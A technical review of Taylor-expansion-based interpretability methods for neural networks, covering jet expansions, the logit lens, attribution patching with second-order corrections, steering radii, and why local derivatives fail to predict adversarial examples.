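They also compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the input, using 1,000 random inputs to a random ReLU network with three layers of ten units. A valid root point must have the same gradient as the input, but none of the four rules they tested achieved this every time. For one rule, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient, and 13.85% gave exactly the same network output as the original input, so those roots could not explain that output at all. The true share of valid roots may be even lower, because a root can have the same gradient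 as the input without lying in the same region. A very small, untrained network is enough to disprove a general claim, but it doesn't show how often the rules fail in practice.

Arras and colleagues offered a partial defence in 2022. They found that z⁺ heatmaps highlighted the right objects in a visual question-answering task, and suggested that the loss of information from later layers might matter mainly in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. The heatmaps changed when they asked a different question, but did not visibly change when they explained a wrong answer to the same question instead of the correct one. Before its final layers, the network combines the question with the image features, so the question can affect the heatmap even if the final layers do not. A heatmap can therefore mark the right object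 without showing why the network preferred one answer to another.

Using different rules in different layers partly helps. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) kept z⁺ for the convolutional layers but used gradient × input for the fully connected layers after them, and the heatmaps then differed between classes. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the heatmaps still depended too little on the later convolutional layers. More recent work still uses the framework but has not settled on a root point. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists two core design choices: the root point and how to divide the contribution of a layer's offsets among its inputs.

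### Four forward paths from two blocks

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works forwards through a residual network and divides its output among paths through blocks, whereas deep Taylor decomposition works backwards from a score. The paper uses jets, which are truncated Taylor expansions treated as functions of both the expansion point and the point where we evaluate them. Let Tₖf(c, y) be the expansion of f around c to order k, evaluated at y. For example, T₀f(c, y) is f(c), and T₁f(c, y) is f(c) + f′(c)(y − c).

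To divide f(a + b) between a and b, choose two weights that add up to 1. Then f(a + b) equals w₁ f(a + b) + w₂ f(a + b), and we can expand the first copy around a and the second around b:

f(a + b) = w₁ Tₖf(a, a + b) + w₂ Tₖf(b, a + b) + remainder.

Now return to a network with two residual blocks, where y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) and y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁). Since y₁ is a sum, we can divide f₂(y₁) in the same way, with one expansion around y₀ and another around f₁(y₀). Apart from the remainder, y₂ then consists of four parts:

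- y₀, which skips both blocks
- f₁(y₀), which goes through block 1 only
- w₁ Tₖf₂(y₀, y₁), which goes through block 2 only
- w₂ Tₖf₂(f₁(y₀), y₁), which goes through both blocks.

A transformer normalises y₂ and then multiplies it by a matrix U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, so these four parts are not yet contributions to the output. The normalisation γ is nonlinear, so Chen and colleagues also expand it around each of the four parts, using four new weights that add up to 1. At order zero, the path through both blocks contributes ω U γ(w₂ f₂(f₁(y₀))), where ω is the path's weight in the expansion of γ.

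In Dherin and Munn's expansion of the same two blocks, the path through both blocks has the value f₂′(y₀) f₁(y₀) before decoding. In the jet expansion at order zero, its value is w₂ f₂(f₁(y₀)). Both are valid ways to split the forward pass. The path sum for the gradient involves no such choice because it follows from the chain rule.

The path names also become less clear at higher orders. To first order, the path "through block 2 only" is w₁[f₂(y₀) + f₂′(y₀) f₁(y₀)], which contains the output of block 1, f₁(y₀). Chen and colleagues suggest treating each order as a separate path to show such interactions, but leave this to future work.

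### The algorithm, its weights and its remainder

For deeper networks, Chen and colleagues turn this calculation into an algorithm. At each block it takes a list of expansion points and does the following:

1. It expands the block's nonlinear function around every point on the list and multiplies each result by its weight.
2. It adds the terms that skip the block, unless it has reached the decoder.
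3. It subtracts the sum of all these terms from the true value and stores the difference as the remainder.

The resulting terms can serve as expansion points for the next block. Using all of them would again give 2ⁿ paths for n blocks, so in practice one selects a few. Evaluating N expansion points to order k takes about as much compute as N forward passes and kN backward passes.

The weights can all be equal, or one can choose them separately for each input to minimize the remainder. With any weights, the output equals the sum of the terms plus the remainder, because the algorithm defines the remainder as the difference between the output and that sum. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the method as rewriting the network, not approximating it. They say that the size of the remainder has to be measured empirically and that the expansion is not unique.

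As with softplus, raising the order does not always make the remainder approach zero. The Taylor series of tanh at 0.5 converges only for steps smaller than 1.65, so it can't be used to split tanh(0.5 + 2) into terms.

### The logit lens as an order-zero jet

A transformer's residual stream is the running sum to which each block adds its output. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, decodes the sum hₗ after an intermediate block l as if it were the final sum. This gives the token the model would predict if the remaining blocks added nothing.

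In jet notation, the decoder is v(h) = U γ(h), and the exact output is v(h_L), where h_L is the final sum. Expanding v around the single point hₗ to order zero gives

v(h_L) = v(hₗ) + remainder.

The first term is the logit lens, and the remainder contains everything the later blocks change. The first-order expansion is v(hₗ) + v′(hₗ)(h_L − hₗ), which Chen and colleagues call an iterative jet lens. Their joint jet lens instead uses each block's output as an expansion point, to show what every block contributes.

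They compared both lenses with the outputs of several GPT-2 and GPT-Neo language models on 100 sentences. The average cosine similarity between the expansion's token scores and the model's was often close to 1, though it varied between models. They left out the second-order iterative lens for the largest GPT-2 model they tested because its similarity was low. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, higher-order lenses gave more meaningful tokens than the logit lens.

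Both lenses have features that make high similarity easier to achieve. From first order on, the iterative lens uses the true final state h_L, which already includes the contributions of all later blocks. The joint lens can use weights chosen to bring its total close to the model's output. A close match therefore shows that the sum of the terms is accurate, but not that each term measures what its block did.

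### Dividing tanh(0.5 + 0.5)

A single tanh unit shows why an accurate total does not determine how much each path contributes. Suppose two paths each deliver 0.5 to the unit, which outputs tanh(1) ≈ 0.762. We expand tanh around 0.5 once for each path and weight each expansion by one half.

| Order | Total of the two jets | Remainder | Share of each path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.299 | 0.231 |
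| 1 | 0.855 | −0.094 | 0.428 |
| 2 | 0.764 | −0.003 | 0.382 |

At second order the remainder is 0.4% of the output. But the two expansions are identical, so their weighted total is 0.764 for any weights that add up to 1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give 0.688 to the first path and 0.076 to the second, and the remainder stays the same. We therefore can't choose between weights by making the remainder smaller.

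Equal shares make sense here because the two paths are interchangeable, but paths in a real network rarely are. Another natural method is to add the paths one at a time. The first 0.5 raises the output from 0 to 0.462 and the second raises it by another 0.300, so each path's share depends on which is added first.

If the paths deliver 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the output is the same but the two second-order expansions differ. The one around 0.8 gives 0.761, and the one around 0.2 gives 0.845. To remove the remainder, we would have to give the first expansion a weight of 0.994 and the second only 0.006, even though deleting the second path would lower the output by 0.098. The optimised weights therefore reflect how well each expansion predicts the total, not how much the output depends on each path.

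### Deleting parts of language models

Chen and colleagues also used individual paths to guess what parts of a language model do. The path directly from a token's embedding to the decoder scores every possible next token based on the current token alone. They evaluated this path for every token in the vocabulary and obtained a table of scored token pairs without running the model on any data. Paths through a single feedforward block or attention head gave similar tables for that component.

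They then deleted some of these components and measured the scores of the tokens that the tables had linked to them. In Llama-2-7B, deleting a feedforward block that seemed to add the suffixes "-ing" and "-ity" lowered the scores by 9.69 and 11.93, which are large effects. Four attention heads in the first block of OLMo-7B had much smaller effects:

| Apparent role of the head | Change in score after deletion |
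|---|---|
| Mathematics and LaTeX | −0.1570 |
| Composing dates | −0.0093 |
| Phrases such as "for … purposes" | −0.0019 |
| "Into account" and "into consideration" | −0.0001 |

A fall of 0.157 in a token's score lowers its odds relative to another token by about 15% if the other token's score stays the same, whereas a fall of 0.0001 lowers them by 0.01%. All the changes were in the expected direction, but the smallest are weak evidence that a head has the role suggested by its table. Chen and colleagues suggest that other components may do the same job, and note that they examined only some of the paths through each head. The next section covers how well gradients predict the effects of such interventions.

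### Sensitivity and adversarial inputs

A method that divides the output well may still describe its sensitivity poorly. In the tanh(0.5 + 0.5) example, the true slope with respect to either path is 0.420. The second-order jet expansion with equal weights has a slope of 0.388, which is 8% too low, although its value is off by only 0.4%. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the slope for the first path falls to 0.359 while the expansion's value stays the same. A small remainder can have a steep slope, so anyone using a jet expansion to study perturbations would have to check the remainder's derivative as well as its size.

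The logit lens has a similar weakness. Each token has a direction in the residual stream along which the lens raises that token's score, but this can be far from the direction to which the model is most sensitive. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the lens directions with the gradients of the token scores through all the remaining layers. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, a 32-layer language model, the two were 75 degrees apart on average. At that angle, a small step along the lens direction raises the token's score by only about a quarter as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

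The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), uses first-order information about the later layers. It averages their Jacobian over 1,000 prompts, multiplies the intermediate state by that average and decodes the result. This gives readable words in some earlier layers where the logit lens does not. But its directions were also 77 degrees from the true gradients in Gu and colleagues' comparison.

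They proved that part of this gap is unavoidable for any lens that uses the same direction in every context. The mean cosine between a fixed direction and a set of gradients can't exceed the square root of the mean cosine between pairs of those gradients. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, this limit was 0.35 because the gradient for the same token varied so much between texts. A method that sends each state through the model's own remaining layers, with a simplified treatment of attention among earlier tokens, reached 0.97. It works by recomputing most of the network for each text instead of replacing it with a fixed linear map.

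None of these studies tests whether a layer-by-layer expansion predicts which small perturbations will change a model's answer. The closest result for jets comes from comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version. The further training that produced the chat model reduced the score on a standard toxicity test from 21.25 to 0, but the total probability that the jet tables gave to toxic token pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377. With the most provocative prompts, the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. The tables were therefore a better guide than the standard test to how the chat model would respond to hostile prompts, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and nobody had optimised the prompts against them.

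The Jacobian lens has also shown Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. A lens can therefore reveal how a model represents an attack, but it does not measure how much the text would have to change for the attack to succeed.

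## How accurate the expansion is inside language models

Chen and colleagues left the size of a jet expansion's remainder to be measured by experiment. Many such measurements exist for simpler first-order expansions inside language models. Researchers often use the gradient to estimate the effect of changing an activation, and they can measure the remainder by making the change and running the model.

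### Activation patching and attribution patching

To find out which parts of a language model produce an answer, researchers run it on two prompts that differ in one detail. A common test, indirect-object identification, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The second prompt swaps the names. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one internal activation, such as the output of an attention head, with its value from the other prompt, and recomputes the later layers. The component's effect is the resulting change in a chosen score, which may be the log-probability of the right name or the margin between the two names' scores.

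Let a be the original activation, a + δ its replacement, and M the score as a function of that activation, with everything else held fixed. (Here δ is a change to an internal activation instead of the input.) The true effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

The model has to be run separately for each component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

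Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a faster substitute, keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion around a:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a)·δ.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components, because the backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network. The error E = Δ − Δ̂ is the remainder of the first-order expansion.

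In the small network f(x₁, x₂) = 2 tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂), suppose a patch changes the input of unit A from 0.5 to 0.1. The output changes by −0.725, but the gradient estimate is −0.629, so the remainder is −0.096. If we instead patch the unit's output from 0.462 to 0.100, the estimate is exact, because f depends linearly on the output of A. The accuracy of attribution patching can therefore depend on whether we patch the input or the output of an activation function.

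### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that have a large effect but receive a small estimate. They found two common causes.

One source of error is the softmax function, which turns a head's attention scores into weights that add up to 1. It becomes almost flat when nearly all the weight is on one token. If only one score varies, its weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score plus a constant. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. A patch that lowers s to 0 reduces the weight by 0.498, but the first-order estimate of the reduction is only 0.015. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.059, which is still far too small. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all heads together, this takes less computation than two forward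 passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, that estimate is only 10% off, but the estimated total falls to 0.01. To make such errors less likely, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

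### Second-order corrections in five model families

These remedies fix particular failures, whereas Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the error of the expansion in general. They split it into two parts:

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ),  |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6.

H is the Hessian of M at a, and L₃ bounds how fast the Hessian changes between a and a + δ. The second-order term can be computed with one Hessian-vector product. Adding it to the estimate leaves only the cubic remainder Φ as error.

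To shrink Φ as well, they divide the patch into K equal steps and make a new second-order expansion at the start of each. The remainder of each step is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³), so the total over K steps is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). With five steps, this bound is 25 times smaller than with one.

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Besides the task with names, the models had to complete factual statements and to name a year later than one in the prompt. On these two tasks, the second prompt had a random token in place of an original one. The error measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

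| Model and task | First order | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

A single second-order step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. On the names task, the first-order estimate was already fairly good, and the second-order step often removed most of the remaining error. On the facts task, the estimate was poor both before and after the step.

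### When the second-order term makes the estimate worse

The exception is Pythia-410M on the names, where one second-order step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that are too large for an expansion around the original activation. We can reproduce the effect in the small network by changing the input of unit A from 0.5 to −1.5.

| Method | Change in the output |
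|---|---|
| First order | −3.15 |
| One second-order step | −6.05 |
| Five second-order steps | −2.80 |
| Exact | −2.73 |

At 0.5, the slope of tanh increases as the input falls. The quadratic term extends this increase at a constant rate to −1.5, but the slope actually peaks at 0 and then decreases. The first-order estimate leaves out both the increase and the decrease, which partly cancel. With five steps, the expansion recalculates the slope and curvature every 0.4 units, so it follows the curve.

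Adding more terms at the same expansion point would not have helped, because a change of 2 is too large for the Taylor series of tanh at 0.5 to converge. Zhang and Wang likewise found that a third-order expansion failed on Pythia-410M. Splitting the patch into five steps reduced the error to 18.0%, slightly below that of the first-order estimate.

After that, the error hardly fell any further. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient at points along the patch, had an error of 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so either the score changes too abruptly between the points, or part of the measured error comes from something other than truncating the expansion. The error also levelled off on the factual task. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 40.7% with five second-order steps and 40.6% with ten gradient steps.

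### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patch, not from the curvature of the patched unit. For neurons in three model families, the second derivative of the score with respect to the neuron's input was 2 to 66 times as large as the second derivative of the activation function. The two derivatives were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

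Their results for different kinds of components complicate this conclusion. The table gives median relative errors for Pythia-410M over many components and prompts, including components with small effects.

| Patched activation | First order | One second-order step |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron input | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron output | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Whole residual stream at one layer | 45.4% | 13.6% |

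The error is eight times as large for a patch to a neuron's input as for a patch to its output, although both feed into the same downstream network. The larger model Pythia-2.8B has a similar gap, with errors of 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs. The obvious difference between the two patches is that only the input still has to pass through the neuron's own activation function. A head's output and the residual stream do not pass through an activation function at the point of the patch, so all their curvature must come from further downstream.

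The path formula for the Hessian may reconcile the findings. A unit contributes Fᵤσ″(zᵤ) to the second derivative of the score with respect to its own input, where Fᵤ is the sensitivity of the score to the unit's output. Zhang and Wang's local correction uses σ″ but omits Fᵤ, which varies widely between neurons. Their comparison therefore shows that σ″ alone is useless for correcting an estimate, but not that the unit's own curvature contributes little. The conclusion about downstream curvature still holds for heads and the residual stream.

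The choice of score also adds curvature. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that most patching effects are linear and additive in the model's raw token scores, whereas log-probability can saturate. Zhang and Wang checked this on 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M and found a first-order error of 33% for the raw score and 41% for the log-probability.

### A reliability score

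The second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|),

which is the size of the first omitted term relative to the estimate. A high score means low reliability. If Φ is small, R̃ is close to the relative error |E|/|Δ̂|, and near 1 the curvature may be strong enough to reverse the estimate's sign. When the input of unit A changes from 0.5 to 0.1, the score is 0.116/0.629 = 0.18 and the actual relative error is 0.15.

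On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score detected relative errors above 50% moderately well. A component with such an error had a higher score than one without in 70% of random pairs. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and almost two thirds of the flags were false alarms. Detection was nearly perfect (above 97%) when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects. Relative errors are erratic when the true effect is close to zero, and such components rarely matter.

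In GPT-2, attention head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, at 0.765. The first-order estimate is only 0.174, which ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads by this estimate would miss it. The head's reliability score of 1.32 indicates that the first-order estimate is unreliable. The second-order estimate of 0.404 moves the head up to 12th place but recovers only about half of the effect.

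Computing the score R̃ takes the same Hessian-vector product as the second-order correction, so anyone who computes R̃ already has the second-order estimate. In practice, R̃ is useful for deciding which components to evaluate with several steps or measure exactly.

### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Measuring the remainder for a few components can also help correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They patched a small representative sample of neurons exactly, took the median error and added it to all the estimates they had not checked. They used the rest of their 256 measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they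 used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

A component's error also tends to recur across prompts of the same task. A quadratic term could produce this pattern, since reversing δ reverses the sign of ∇M·δ but not of δᵀHδ. Zhang and colleagues measured attention heads on some prompts and used each head's mean error to correct its average effect on new ones. The correction lowered the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models on factual completion, but raised it by 52% in one of them on the names task. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimated effect was large, and the errors on those prompts were apparently not typical.

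Errors that share a sign matter most when we add or average many estimates, because they accumulate instead of cancelling.

### How far a steering direction stays linear

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple m of a direction v to the residual stream. The direction might represent a topic or a personality trait. Many studies use m = 1. A LessWrong post from May 2026, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, calculates how large m can be before the effect stops being proportional to m.

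Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the absolute values of the first three derivatives of the loss along v. The linear term of the Taylor expansion then has size g₁m, and the next two terms have sizes ½g₂m² and ⅙g₃m³. Choose a tolerance τ, for example 0.5, and require the quadratic and cubic terms together to stay below τ times the linear one. At the limit,

½g₂m² + ⅙g₃m³ = τg₁m.

Dividing by m leaves a quadratic equation, whose positive solution is the steering radius:

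m = [√(9g₂² + 24τg₁g₃) − 3g₂] / (2g₃).

If the third derivative is negligible, the radius is 2τg₁/g₂, so it is larger in directions where the slope is large relative to the curvature.

The radius can be too small because the formula adds absolute values. In the small network, the direction (−1, −1) has g₁ = 3.15, g₂ = 5.81 and g₃ = 9.04, which gives a radius of 0.44 for τ = 0.5. At that distance the true change differs from the linear prediction by only 19%, because the quadratic and cubic terms have opposite signs. The difference reaches 50% only at m ≈ 1.9. The radius can also be too large, because the formula omits all terms beyond the third.

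The post compares the predicted radius with measurements on eight language models, including two that are not transformers, using 120 inputs per model and seven methods of finding directions. Correlations between the predicted and measured radii ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, excluding examples where the measurement could not resolve a radius. At m = 1, the effect was usually no longer linear. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, 52% to 100% of inputs failed the linearity test, with a median of 92%. In a related check, attribution patching captured only 23% to 47% of the actual effect. This fits the results of Zhang and Wang, whose first-order errors were also largest for the residual stream.

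Using the radius to choose the strength of steering worked less well. One benchmark tests whether steering can make a model forget dangerous knowledge without losing its general abilities. The standard method, which pushes along ten directions with a fixed multiplier, passed the test. Its multiplier was 3 to 54 times the radius, depending on the tolerance. At every tolerance, replacing the multiplier with the radius removed less of the knowledge and also reduced general abilities below the required level. The radius marks where the model's response stops being proportional to the push, and a useful push may be much larger.

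A second test changed a chat model's personality. A multiplier based on the radius did better than the strongest fixed multiplier on both effect and coherence in 37 of 45 cases when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and in 21 when a smaller model was. The study is a forum post with public code and seems to have no paper version, so its results have less support than the work on attribution patching, but the derivation of the radius does not depend on them.

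### From patches to input perturbations

A language model converts each token into a vector before the first block, so changing these vectors patches the network's earliest activation. The error split, the reliability score and the multi-step correction therefore apply unchanged to a given input perturbation. They also apply to changes in an image's pixels if the network is smooth.

The measured error sizes may not generalize. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ for each patch by comparing Hessian-vector products at three points. In GPT-2, the median fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which suggests that the effects of changes near the input, which pass through the whole network, are the hardest to extrapolate. Gemma-2-2B had no such trend. Three points can miss where the Hessian changes fastest. The resulting limit on Φ was too low for 18% of the GPT-2 patches, mostly in the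 first layer, so it isn't a guaranteed bound.

Attribution patching also considers one component at a time, whereas an attack on an image changes thousands of pixels at once. For such an attack, the quadratic term includes interactions between pixels, which separate estimates for each pixel would leave out.

The most important difference is who chooses δ. An experimenter picks the two prompts that determine the patch without knowing how well the expansion will predict its effect. An attacker searches all perturbations up to a given size for the most harmful one, and may find it in a direction where the expansion is far less accurate than usual. The median error over thousands of patches can be low even if there are a few such directions.

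Language models have strongly curved directions of this kind. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) calculated the Hessian of a steering loss and found that the curvature varied greatly across directions. Pushing the model along the most curved directions reversed the intended behaviour. Ordinary steering vectors had only a small component in these directions, but it caused a disproportionate share of the change in the model's output. Removing it improved the generated text.

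## What the derivatives at one input cannot show about adversarial examples

An attacker can choose any input within the perturbation budget, but a Taylor expansion uses only the derivatives at the original input. Those derivatives may not reveal a change in the network's behavior a short distance away.

### A function that is flat at the input

Suppose that a network with one input computes the margin

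f(x) = 1 − 50 max(0, x − 0.05).

The derivatives at one input can miss a nearby adversarial example even when the network has a single ReLU unit. Suppose the margin is 1 − 50 ReLU(x − 0.05). At x = 0 the unit is inactive, so the margin is 1 and every derivative is zero. The Taylor polynomial of any order is therefore the constant 1, and by this approximation no perturbation changes the class. But the unit switches on at x = 0.05, and the margin reaches zero at x = 0.07.

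The crease is not essential. Let f(x) = 1 for x ≤ 0.05, and

f(x) = 1 − exp(1 − 0.02/(x − 0.05)) for x > 0.05.

This function has derivatives of every order at every x, including x = 0.05, because the exponential approaches zero there faster than any power of x − 0.05. Its derivatives at x = 0 are all zero, and it also reaches zero at x = 0.07.

A network of tanh or softplus units can't have all its derivatives equal to zero at a point unless it is constant, because its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere. This helps very little in practice. If we replace the ReLU unit in the first example with a softplus unit with α = 1,000, the margin still reaches zero almost exactly at 0.07, but the slope at x = 0 is only about −10⁻²⁰. As with softplus units in general, the Taylor series at x = 0 stops converging just past the crease, which in this example is before the point where the class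 changes.

No finite set of derivatives at a point can bound the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For any k, the function 1 − (x/r)ᵏ⁺¹ has the same first k derivatives at x = 0 as the constant 1, but it reaches zero at x = r, and r can be as small as we like. To bound the distance, we would also need a limit on the next derivative, which in this example has size (k + 1)!/rᵏ⁺¹ and grows without limit as r shrinks.

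Derivatives can also predict a class change that never happens. If the margin is 1 − ½ tanh(100x), its slope at x = 0 is −50, so the linear estimate predicts a class change at x = 0.02, but the margin never falls below 0.5.

### Where the error comes from in a ReLU network

Within a linear region the first-order expansion is exact, so all of its error comes from creases between x and x + δ. We can write this error down exactly. Along the line x + tδ, from t = 0 to t = 1, the margin consists of straight pieces whose slope jumps at each crease. A jump at t = tᵤ affects the rest of the line, which has length 1 − tᵤ. Adding up the jumps gives

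remainder = Σᵤ Fᵤ |żᵤ| (1 − tᵤ),

with one term for each time a unit u switches on or off. As in the Hessian formula, Fᵤ is the sensitivity of the margin to the unit's output, and żᵤ is the rate at which the unit's input changes with t. Both take their values at the crease.

The ReLU version of the small network is f(x₁, x₂) = 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂). As x₂ falls from 0 to −1 with x₁ fixed at 0.5, unit A switches off at the halfway point. It has Fᵤ = 2 and |żᵤ| = 1, so the remainder is 2 × 1 × ½ = 1. This is the difference between the change the gradient predicts, −3, and the true change, −2.

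A line can therefore cross many creases with little error if the jumps are small or cancel, but a single large jump can make the prediction badly wrong. The derivatives of f at x contain none of these terms, although the network's internal activations show which units are close to switching.

In *On Explaining Neural Network Robustness with Activation Path*, Jiang uses this difference to separate inputs that are vulnerable because the network is steep around them from those that are vulnerable because of what Jiang calls float neurons. Most neurons make a stable contribution to the output near a given input, but float neurons, a minority, can change the prediction greatly. An input gradient can reveal steepness at x but can miss a float neuron.

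### Exact measurements along a line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, by Sotoudeh and Thakur, tests the linear explanation with an algorithm that finds every crease on the line between two inputs. A linear layer maps a straight segment to a straight segment. At a ReLU layer, each unit's input changes linearly along the segment, so it crosses zero at most once, at a point that can be calculated from its values at the two ends. The algorithm cuts the segment at all these points and passes the pieces to the next layer. It often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

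One study drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to adversarial versions made with a single gradient step. For one photograph of a bird, it counted 213 pieces of the network's function per unit of distance in the adversarial direction and 129 in a random direction.

The count was repeated for networks trained on PGD attacks and for networks trained with DiffAI, which trains on computed bounds covering every perturbation up to a set size. The table gives median ratios of crease density.

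| Comparison | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial ÷ random direction, ordinary training | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| Adversarial ÷ random direction, PGD training | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| Adversarial ÷ random direction, DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |
| Ordinary ÷ PGD training, adversarial direction | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary ÷ DiffAI, adversarial direction | 3.05 | 3.37 |

Robust training reduced the number of creases in most cases, but the PGD-trained MNIST network had slightly more than the ordinarily trained one. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer creases makes a network robust or a third factor causes both.

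The creases would matter little if the gradient barely changed across them, so they also compared the gradient at each image with the gradient in each piece along the line, weighted by length. The average difference was over 250%, and they concluded that the tangent plane is a poor approximation between an image and its adversarial version.

This is strong evidence against near-linearity, but it doesn't measure the error in the predicted change in the score. That error depends only on the gradient's component along the line, and errors in different pieces can cancel. The adversarial images in the experiment also came from a single step along the original gradient, so the gradient gave a harmful direction even though the network was not linear along it.

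Another of their experiments shows how much creases can average out. On lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 image, three convolutional networks had on average 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 linear pieces. Sampling the gradient at about 92, 92 and 223 points, respectively, was enough to estimate its average along the line to within 5%, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points. The estimate therefore needed far fewer gradients than there were pieces, but a single gradient was not enough.

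### How gradients decorrelate with depth and distance

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues calculated the correlation between a random ReLU network's gradients at two different inputs. Because different path weights are uncorrelated, only paths active at both inputs contribute to it. The calculation assumes that half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, so half the units active for one input are also active for the other. After L layers the correlation is 1/2ᴸ, which is 0.1% for ten layers and about 0.000006% for 24.

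Skip connections slow the decay in correlation. A path that skips a block is the same at both inputs, while a path through it loses half its correlation, so on average each block multiplies the correlation by ¾. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using its average and spread over a batch of examples, slows the decay further, to about 1/√L for a network with L layers. For a 100-layer residual network with batch normalisation, the predicted correlation is 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each block's output by 0.1.

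These figures apply to pairs of unrelated inputs, but an adversarial example lies very close to the original. To see the effect of distance, the researchers plotted the gradients of random single-input networks at 256 points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, even though neighbouring points were only 0.016 apart.

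Counting shared paths also suggests that if two inputs share a fraction q of their active units in each of L layers, the correlation between their gradients is about qᴸ. With 24 layers, the correlation is 0.79 for q = 0.99 but only 0.08 for q = 0.9. A small change in the set of active units can therefore replace most of the gradient in a deep network. This is compatible with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, in which the gradient hardly changes, because the theorem applies to a fixed depth and a very small step.

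Both results concern random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Trained networks still have creases, though. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (Balduzzi, McWilliams and Butler-Yeoman, 2017) explains that, for expansions in the weights, the gradient on one side of a crease gives an optimiser no information about the other side, so the optimiser has to compute the gradient again after crossing. Attacks that take many steps likewise recompute the gradient with respect to the input.

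### Masked gradients

A network's design or training can also make its gradients uninformative. In gradient masking, the gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, although such examples still exist.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes an ordinary, vulnerable classifier with one added step, which rounds every pixel up to the next of 255 levels before the image enters the network. Rounding changes each pixel by less than 1/255, so the classifier's answers hardly change and most adversarial examples still work. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the input gradient is zero at almost every image, and a first-order expansion predicts perfect robustness.

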